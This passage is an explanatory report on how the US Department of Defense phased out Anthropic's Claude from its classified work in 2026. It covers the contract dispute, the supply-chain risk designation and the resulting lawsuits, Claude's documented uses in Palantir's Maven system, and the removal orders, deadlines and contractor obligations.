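# How the Pentagon replaced Claude in its classified work in 2026

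## What was the Pentagon replacing, and why?

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense gave itself six months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude was then the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours, and the department signed more suppliers in May. By early October the department said it had stopped using Anthropic products. As of December 2026 the switch is largely complete, though a lawsuit over its legal basis continues.

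The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and both sides use that name in their statements. "The Pentagon" is its everyday name, after the headquarters building.

### The company, the model and the network

Anthropic is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Former leaders of OpenAI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started it in 2021. It sells Claude to businesses and government agencies.

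Claude is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then produces new text a fragment at a time in response to input from a person or another program. Much of the work in a military headquarters is reading and writing, so one model can serve users as different as an analyst summarizing reports and a programmer looking for a bug in code.

A classified network is a government computer network that may hold secret or top secret information. It is cut off from the public internet, so people working on it cannot open a chatbot's website. A copy of the AI model has to run on servers inside the network, and an official first has to decide that the servers and their software are secure enough. A company cannot offer even an excellent model there without an approved place to run it.

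### How Claude got there first

Anthropic solved that problem by relying on other companies' approvals. On November 7, 2024, it announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that sells software to defense and intelligence agencies, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to the partners' joint release, agencies would use Claude 3 and 3.5, the current versions at the time, inside Palantir's AI Platform. Amazon's SageMaker service would help run the model, and Palantir would host it in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6.

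Impact Levels are the department's scale for how sensitive the data in a cloud service may be. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, one step below top secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Few companies had that accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described the Level 6 environment as one of Palantir's most strictly vetted systems.

Palantir was an integrator, meaning it built the AI model into software for military users. They work in Palantir's program, which uses the model for a particular step. So what the Pentagon later had to replace was largely a component of Palantir's product.

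The partners expected Claude to help officials process large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents and make decisions under time pressure, while leaving the authority to decide with the officials. Their launch announcement included no military results. The only measured gain it reported was at an American insurer, which had used 78 AI agents running on Palantir's platform and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours.

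Seven months later, Anthropic announced models built only for U.S. national security customers. According to its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), only people working in classified environments could use them, and agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" already had them. Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the company had tailored the models to handle classified material better, understand intelligence and defense documents, recognize more languages and dialects, and interpret cybersecurity data. Anthropic also said that the models went through the same safety testing as its others.

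In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote early that year that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put models on the government's classified networks, the first to put them in the National Laboratories and the first to supply custom models to national security customers. He listed intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. These are the company's own claims and deserve some caution. But as the dispute came to a head, Axios reported in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

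### The four awards of July 2025

The department had not planned to depend on one supplier. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which was the most the department could spend under it, though actual spending could be far lower.

The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a chain of steps instead of answering a single question. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) wanted these across warfighting, intelligence and ordinary business systems. According to the same announcement, senior headquarters and the combatant commands could also use generative models through a general-purpose Army workspace, and the wider department would get them inside data platforms it already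 ran. One of those platforms was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for viewing intelligence and planning operations.

Anthropic had a head start of at least eight months on classified networks, although the four companies were equal on paper. When it announced its own award, it wrote that Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir. In early 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were still available only on unclassified systems. Their makers had lifted the ordinary safeguards for the department's use there, Axios reported, and talks about bringing them into classified work became more urgent as the dispute with Anthropic grew.

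Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", and that this would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that if the one model had been Gemini and it had fallen behind its rivals, the troops would have been stuck with it. This is a fair point, and the four awards suggest that the department saw the value of several suppliers before the dispute began. But it is a reason to add models and does not explain why the Pentagon had to remove Claude.

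### The quarrel over terms

Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already bad. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and it hired several officials from the Biden administration. That October David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of using fear to win regulation that favored it.

The Pentagon and Anthropic split over a contract term. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept an "all lawful purposes" clause, which would let it use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the vendor. Anthropic would accept the clause only if it excluded using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to power fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. According to Amodei, neither use had ever been part of Anthropic's contracts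 with the department. If so, the Pentagon was the side seeking to change the terms.

The Pentagon said that the military must be able to use technology for all lawful purposes, and that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical capability and putting troops at risk (quoted in O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a post that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, 2026, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*).

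Officials also had a practical objection, telling Axios that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to argue over individual uses before or after the fact. Hegseth later said in court that a model with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. This is the most concrete of the Pentagon's arguments for a commander, because it concerns whether a tool will work when needed.

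Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a full picture of a person's life, for everyone in a population. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

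Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defense. But he wrote that current models were not reliable enough for them and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable, but he said the department had not accepted.

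In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) answered the charge that Anthropic was meddling in military command. He said that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". He had also written that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that, as far as it knew, the exceptions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude.

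The surveillance example shows why the two sides had little room to compromise on wording. Amodei himself says that buying commercial data without a warrant is at least partly legal today. A clause that permits every lawful use therefore permits what Anthropic wanted to rule out, and a promise by the Pentagon to obey the law could not have met the objection. The Pentagon saw no reason why a software company should prohibit uses that Congress had not prohibited.

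It is harder to say whether the limits stayed clear of operations. Even when a ban covers a whole area of use rather than a single mission, someone has to judge whether a given task falls inside that area. If the vendor judges, it gains some say over operations, as the Pentagon feared, and if the military judges, the vendor has to trust it to observe the limit. Axios's sources disagreed about whether Anthropic could see enough of the department's work to know how Claude was used. One doubted it, while another said that the company had that visibility and was confident that the department followed its policies.

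One episode seemed to confirm the Pentagon's fear. The military used Claude in the raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the Pentagon says that an Anthropic executive raised concerns afterwards. Anthropic denies this, and no public evidence shows which account is right.

Executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Amodei's worries about weapons, according to Axios. One person with knowledge of the talks said that developers did not fully understand how their models would respond in certain situations, or why. A weapon that could bring down a swarm of drones almost instantly might, with some small probability, fire on a civilian airliner. The Pentagon's position was that weighing such risks was the military's job, and it intended to make every supplier accept this. Axios also reported that someone involved in the dispute admitted the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to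 set the tone for talks with the other three companies.

### What a supply-chain risk designation is

The Pentagon could have ended its contract and bought elsewhere, and Amodei wrote that it was entitled to choose suppliers that shared its vision. Instead, it threatened two stronger measures. It threatened to force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. It also threatened a supply-chain risk designation, which it carried out.

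Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems, and it lets the department exclude them from its contracts. The definition in federal law, which O'Brien and Toropin quote, covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, hide an "unwanted function" in it or otherwise subvert it to spy on it or make it work badly. A clear example would be network equipment with a hidden back door for a foreign intelligence service. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments. Amodei wrote that no American company had ever received it.

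The scope of the designation was disputed. Hegseth's order, reproduced in WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*, required every contractor, supplier and partner of the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. Amodei read the formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 as much narrower, covering the use of Claude as a direct part of a contract with the department but not a contractor's other business with Anthropic. Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense.

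Both Democrats and Republicans criticized the move. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the armed services and intelligence committees, called it a dangerous misuse of a tool meant for technology controlled by an adversary. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called it "massive overreach". A group of former officials and policy experts, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, told lawmakers that the tool existed to keep out companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. Their complaint has force because the definition concerns subversion by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly.

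Amodei added that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the more a military depends on a product, the more it has to fear from a supplier that can restrict it. The Pentagon argued along these lines.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear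 the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

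## Which classified work depended on Claude?

The best-documented case is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to press reports, partly supported by named officials, the military also used Claude in the war against Iran and in the January 2026 raid in Venezuela. Court records describe further work with Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Most of this evidence is about whether the military used Claude, and far less is about what Claude contributed to any one operation.

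### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System is one product of the project. The fullest public account of the system is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

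Maven is meant to relieve a shortage of analysts. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones filmed far more than anyone could watch, and other intelligence arrived through separate systems with incompatible formats. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said that people had spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven puts sources such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at Central Command, which runs U.S. operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number had grown significantly since.

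The department has publicly demonstrated how a strike works in the program. Image-recognition software marks a possible target with a yellow box. The user selects it, compares the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same system.

The Joint Staff, the combatant commands, parts of the intelligence agencies and NATO allies all use Maven. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by 2026, projecting from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. That estimate includes Maven users who did not use Claude. The Marine Corps planned to use Maven without it. *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* (Rozouvan and Barton, March 20) reports that Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marines' Project Dynamis, gave the department's new guidance as the reason.

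### What Claude did inside Maven

The yellow boxes come from computer-vision models, which specialize in finding objects in images, rather than from Claude. Maven used Claude through Palantir's AI Platform, which connects Maven to language models. CSIS writes that Anthropic's models had powered all of Maven's language-model functions up to the time of its article.

Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe several such functions. One lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Another offers assistants with access to an organization's information and tools, and a third lets people without programming skills build small functions that call a language model. A fourth is a searchable library of the rules on sharing intelligence with allies, which is notoriously slow work.

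*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a CBS News report, cites a source with direct knowledge of Claude's military capabilities, who said its main task was sifting through large numbers of intelligence reports. According to the source, Claude looked for patterns, summarized findings and brought up relevant information faster than a human analyst could. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, has described similar uses for language models in general. He said they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and draft courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models.

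Axios reported that the military had used Claude to analyze satellite imagery, but it is less clear whether Claude examined the images itself. It may instead have analyzed text and data that other software had extracted from them.

Maven also used many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, a Reuters report carried by ARY News. Another Reuters report, on WDEZ, described developers who did not want to lose the agents they had created to search through vast amounts of data. CSIS considers it possible that developers also used Claude Code on Maven's own underlying software, but neither the government nor its contractors have said so.

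An unnamed official at the geospatial agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but this is one person's estimate. In Maven's most striking published result, from exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion that had more than 2,000 staff. Claude can have had little to do with that result, because Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership only in November 2024.

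### The war against Iran

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, the day after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times as many as was possible before Maven existed.

The Washington Post connected Claude to those strikes in a report that The News reprinted as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Three people familiar with Maven told the Post that the system, with Claude built into it, was providing targeting and ranking targets in real time. Two of them said that Claude, paired with Maven, had come into daily use across most of the military over the previous year. The Decoder, citing the Post, also reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets and given precise coordinates for them.

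*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios".

The best confirmation from a named official came from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported his mid-March estimate that it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products then in use in the Iran operations. The use is therefore well established, but Stanley's estimate gives no detail about the tasks.

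Claude's role in Maven does not show that Claude proposed targets. Maven did propose targets, but it has other software that finds objects and recommends weapons, and the coordinates in the Post's account could have come from that software. The most direct public link between Claude and targeting is the Journal's phrase "target identification", which could cover anything from naming a site to summarizing old reports about it. Claude's use in the Iran campaign through Maven was also an inference at first. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, called it likely in early March because of the earlier use in Venezuela and Palantir's ties to the Pentagon.

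A court filing in June made it harder to assign credit. Stanley said under oath that xAI's Grok was already in use in Project Maven, and that Maven had enabled U.S. forces to hit 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reported that he also praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency" Grok made possible.

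The Justice Department submitted his testimony to defend an xAI data center's gas turbines against an environmental lawsuit, so the government had a reason to stress Grok's military value. In the week of March 9, CBS News still described Anthropic as the only company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems. Claude is therefore more likely than Grok to have been the language model used in the opening days of the war. No public evidence shows how the work was divided between them in the later months.

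### The raid in Venezuela

U.S. forces captured Nicolás Maduro in early January 2026. Axios's *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said the military used Claude during the operation, not just to prepare for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* reports that, according to The Wall Street Journal's sources, the military used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir.

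Emil Michael later said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir after the raid whether its AI had been involved (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a warning. He imagined the software failing or refusing a request in "the next fight like this one", with troops at risk. He told Hegseth, and by his account the department's leaders then realized how much they depended on a single supplier.

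Michael's fear makes sense only if Claude had some real part in the raid, so his account supports the anonymous ones. But he does not say what would have stopped working without Claude. Losing it would have slowed people down if it was summarizing incoming reports, but would have been far worse if it carried the only link between two units. Nobody has publicly described Claude as such a link.

The evidence is better on why Claude was hard to replace. An official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the other companies were "just behind" in specialized government applications. Michael's reason was that Anthropic's rivals had been less aggressive in placing their own engineers with customers.

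### Claude Gov and work outside Maven

The firmest facts about the rest are those the judge in the San Francisco lawsuit listed as undisputed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department had used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, three months before its public announcement. Defense contractors also supplied the government with products that contained Claude or that they had made with its help.

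Claude Gov is less likely than the civilian model to refuse a request about classified documents, military operations or threats. Its contract terms were also looser, and by January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists further defense applications, including complex software projects that Claude could complete on its own for cyber operations. But Anthropic wrote that list to persuade a court of its own usefulness, and much of it describes what the model can do rather than what the Pentagon did with it.

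According to the complaint, the $200 million award of July 2025 called for Anthropic to help the department find uses for AI and eventually design a prototype. Claude had already been deployed in classified work through contractors' platforms, so canceling the award alone would not have removed Claude from those platforms.

Michael's September progress report also points to work outside Maven. According to Vincent, he told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that everything in Maven or otherwise involving Palantir had moved months before. The remaining tenth must therefore have been work that did not involve Palantir.

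This is hard to reconcile with a BBC report published a month later, in which several sources said the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's report, lists the tasks as organizing satellite images and drone footage, helping to identify possible military targets, and supporting research and intelligence gathering. If Michael and the BBC's sources are both right, some of the Iran work ran outside Palantir's software, but Michael's "all" may have been an overstatement.

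### How far Claude was from a weapon

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who does research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain tightly controlled parts of the classified environment. People used it more like a chatbot than like an agent that could move through systems and act on its own. It was not connected to effectors, the military's term for things that produce a physical result, so it could not fire a weapon.

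Maven users could order a strike in the same program that contained Claude, but this does not show that Claude could order one. A program can contain a language model and a strike command without connecting them, much as an email program can suggest a reply that only the user can send. Developers had also built agents with Claude. The agents Reuters described searched data, and software of that kind can carry out many steps without supervision and still have no access to a weapon.

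Anthropic's usage policy banned fully autonomous weapons, but the court found that the policy was purely a contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. If Kahn is right, the way the Pentagon and its integrators had built the system, rather than the ban, kept Claude from firing weapons, and they could have changed the system without Anthropic's help.

Her account also does not show how much Claude influenced decisions. An officer who approves a strike may be relying on Claude's summary of reports the officer has never read. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran and striking most of them. He stressed that a human was still in the loop. At that pace, though, the value of that human review depends largely on how much time each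 person has and what else they can check.

### Permission, orders and actual use

Some claims about how widely Claude was used rest on documents that do not show it was in use. The main example is the March 6 memo that ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Such an order is a natural precaution for the most sensitive systems, and it does not show that anyone had found Claude in them.

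Beyond that order, there is no public evidence that Claude was used in nuclear weapons systems. There is slightly more evidence for missile defense. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had agreed to allow that use (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the military may never have acted on the permission. The evidence is stronger for cyber operations, because the contract terms allowed offensive ones and Amodei named cyber operations among the department's uses of Claude. Still, no one has publicly identified a particular operation or system.

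### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170 dead, most of them students; other reports give lower figures. The New York Times, citing U.S. officials, reported that a continuing investigation had found the United States responsible.

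Because Maven helped select targets that day and contained Claude, reporters asked whether AI had played a part. A senior defense official declined to answer, citing the investigation, according to *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, a Bloomberg report that ran in The Star. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played. He called the strike "a really terrible thing" and said the use of Claude had not violated Anthropic's policies because a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

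Those two statements are compatible. Under Anthropic's rules, human approval separates a permitted use from a fully autonomous weapon, but it doesn't show whether the person who approved this strike had bad information, or whether a model supplied it. An outdated map, a mistaken analyst or a faulty summary could each lead a careful officer to the same error. It has not been publicly established whether AI played a part in the strike.

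### What is not public

Nobody outside the government and its contractors can say how many people used Claude on classified networks. The Maven figures are the closest substitute, but they include some people who did not use Claude and leave out some who used it outside Maven. Michael gave a figure of 90 percent but not the total, so the remaining 10 percent could be a handful of small tools or one large system.

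In March, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products, according to the Reuters report on WDEZ, but no count of the results is public either. Counting would be difficult in any case, because a product that contains Claude stops working without it, while one whose programmers used Claude to write the code keeps working.

Claude's exact role in targeting is the largest gap in the public record. Bloomberg wrote in May that the full extent of its use there was not public. Later reports have added tasks but have not described how any single target passed through the system. Anthropic cannot supply these details either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not directly see how the department used its model, which settles a point Axios's sources had disagreed on in February. Claude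 Gov attaches a risk score to each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores.

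## What was ordered, of whom, and by what date?

The public record contains much more about the orders to remove Claude than about the work Claude did. On February 27, 2026, President Trump and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to remove it, and two later memos moved the deadline from August 27 to September 29. The orders covered the department's commands and offices, as well as companies that used Anthropic's products in work on defense contracts.

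### How the deadline moved

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies "like the Department of War". A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic would keep serving the department for "no more than six months". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced both posts in its August ruling. Some accounts wrongly say the six-month deadline was set in May. Six months from then would have ended in November, weeks after the department said it had stopped using Anthropic products.

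A March 6 memo from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, explained how the removal should work, which neither post had done, and allowed 180 days for it. On April 2 she issued a second memo that restarted the 180-day period.

| Date in 2026 | Order | Time allowed | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth's post on X | Six months | August 27 |
| March 6 | Davies's first memo | 180 days | September 2 |
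| April 2 | Davies's second memo | 180 days | September 29 |

These dates come from *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) by Breaking Defense, which also found the September 29 deadline on an official website for reporting compliance. The court says Davies sent the first memo on March 5, which would change that memo's deadline by only a day. No one had reported the September 29 date before the article appeared in the summer, so a company that relied on the news would have been working toward September 2.

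The two memos are almost identical, except that the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". This is probably because a March injunction against one of the two designations took effect on April 2, the date of the second memo. *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (MLex, 2026) reports that the government listed an April 2 memo to senior leaders among its steps to comply, and said the department would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers". The second memo kept the removal order but gave the department's staff and contractors 27 more days to carry it out.

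The phase-out began before May, although so much happened that month that it is easy to mistake for the start. Bloomberg Government had reported in mid-March that efforts to install a different language model were already under way. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department announced agreements with seven technology companies on May 1. On May 21, when almost half of the original six months had passed, the Air Force issued its own removal order, and the first report appeared that the Pentagon was testing rival models. In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) named the makers of those models as OpenAI, Google and xAI.

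### What the government's own offices had to do

Civilian agencies mostly acted within days. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI portal right after Trump's post. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury Department had removed it by the end of the following week. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". An office that uses a chatbot through a website or portal can often block it in an afternoon, but the Pentagon had Claude inside other companies' software, on networks where few other models had permission to run.

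Civilian agencies later reversed their removals. *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026) summarizes an April 6 report in which the government told the court that agencies had withdrawn their earlier guidance, restored access to Anthropic's products and told contractors to reinstate them. A company with both civilian and defense customers could therefore be told to reinstate Claude and to remove it in the same month.

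Davies ordered Pentagon units to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" and from the lists and online marketplaces that military offices use to buy technology. She told officials to start with the systems that support critical missions.

Her reason, quoted by CBS News, was that adversaries could exploit vulnerabilities in ways that posed "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". A danger of that kind is hard to reconcile with a six-month wait. Defense One (2026) pointed out in February that Hegseth had not explained why a supply-chain risk could stay on classified networks for so long. The practical explanation is that the military was using Claude and had no replacement ready. That may justify the wait, but it also suggests that the department thought losing Claude immediately was the greater danger.

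The orders also required Anthropic to keep serving a customer that had just banned it, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. The threat was probably unnecessary because, according to the court, Amodei had repeatedly offered during the negotiations to help remove Claude if the department decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

Each military service then had to turn Davies's memo into instructions for its own units. The Air Force issued its order seven weeks after the April memo. The order is less than a page long and, according to Breaking Defense, contains no explanation for the delay. The 180 days ran from the date on Davies's memo, so the time each office spent passing the order along reduced the time left to carry it out.

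### The exemption rule

Under Davies's March memo, a unit could keep using Claude past the deadline only if she granted it an exemption. She would consider one only if a critical task directly supported national security operations and there was "no viable alternative" to Anthropic's product. The unit also had to send in a detailed plan for reducing the risk. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) adds that the memo reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances". The April memo presumably kept the rule, since its text is nearly the same.

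Vital work could still fail this test if another model could do it. In early March, when Claude was reportedly the only language model on the classified networks, much of the work there might have passed. Each model the department added made it harder to argue that Claude had no substitute. Much would also have depended on whether Davies considered a slower or less accurate model "viable".

The rule let Pentagon units request waivers, so a contractor that depended on Claude would presumably have needed its military customer to apply. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer at McCarter & English, told Alper he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". He saw the rule as an admission that most vendors would struggle to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their entire supply chain.

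As of early December 2026, no exemption is publicly known, nor is the number of requests. This is weak evidence that Davies granted none, because the department would have little reason to announce an exemption, which by definition would concern important national security work.

The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, according to news reports that the court cited. Anthropic was offering Mythos to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The court did not describe the deployment as an exemption, and the agency would not have needed one so long before the deadline. Still, it is odd that one part of the department adopted a new Anthropic product while the rest was under orders to remove the old ones.

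### How the ban on contractors narrowed

Read literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" between military contractors and Anthropic covered Amazon and Google, which supply the military and sell access to Claude. They would have had to give up one business or the other.

The government never withdrew those words, but it stopped defending them. It conceded in the San Francisco lawsuit that no statute allowed Hegseth to order such a boycott. It also said it did not intend to terminate contractors for doing business with Anthropic outside their work for the department, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026). The appeals court in Washington described the narrower ban in an April order, quoted in *US court refuses to stay Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The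 Pentagon had barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work, but "has not prohibited contractors from using Claude" for other customers.

The rules for defense work itself were less clear. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), Justice Department lawyers told the San Francisco court that the designation at issue there applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular project. They said a contractor could even use Claude under an ordinary license to write software for a national security system, but that the department could forbid such use by other means. Davies's March memo seems to have done so, because it told companies to stop using all Anthropic products on work related to Pentagon contracts. A contractor who read only the lawyers' statements could have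 concluded that it was allowed to keep a tool that the memo told it to remove.

Companies also had reasons to obey the broader ban even where it had no legal force. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, and the judge noted that it could enforce Hegseth's post by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. In March, before the injunction, many defense contractors were looking for ways to stop relying on Claude. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

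### What contractors had to do

The March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, which had to certify full compliance by the 180-day deadline. Davies also wanted the restriction written into all current and future contracts.

Some contractors had further duties under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law behind the designation that the injunction did not cover. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) explains that contract clauses under this law generally require a company to make a reasonable inquiry into whether it uses the banned product. If the company finds a covered use, it must report that use within three business days and plan how to reduce the risk.

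On July 9, for example, the Air Force Research Laboratory sent a notice to its contractors, the outside companies it pays to develop technology for the Air Force. They had to find and report every use of Anthropic's products in their systems by August 1, then remove the products completely by September 1. They reported through an online form that Microsoft hosts and anyone can open.

The laboratory set its removal date four weeks before the department's to allow time for paperwork and any necessary contract changes. But by July 9, 98 of the April memo's 180 days had passed. A contractor first hearing of the order that day had 23 days to finish its inventory and another month to replace whatever it found. The notice told contractors to disregard it if they had already answered an earlier one, so some had heard sooner. If the April memo kept the 30-day rule for notifying contractors, all of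 them should have heard by early May, before the Air Force issued its order.

Some large contractors moved faster. In April, General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone, sent its suppliers a letter, *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026), telling them to review Davies's memo and all their orders from the company, and to "take appropriate measures, as needed". General Atomics warned that it might ask them to confirm compliance, but it did not explain how to check for Claude or set a date for reporting back. It also still described Anthropic's products as an unacceptable supply chain risk, the phrase that Davies dropped on April 2.

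### Why the inventory was hard

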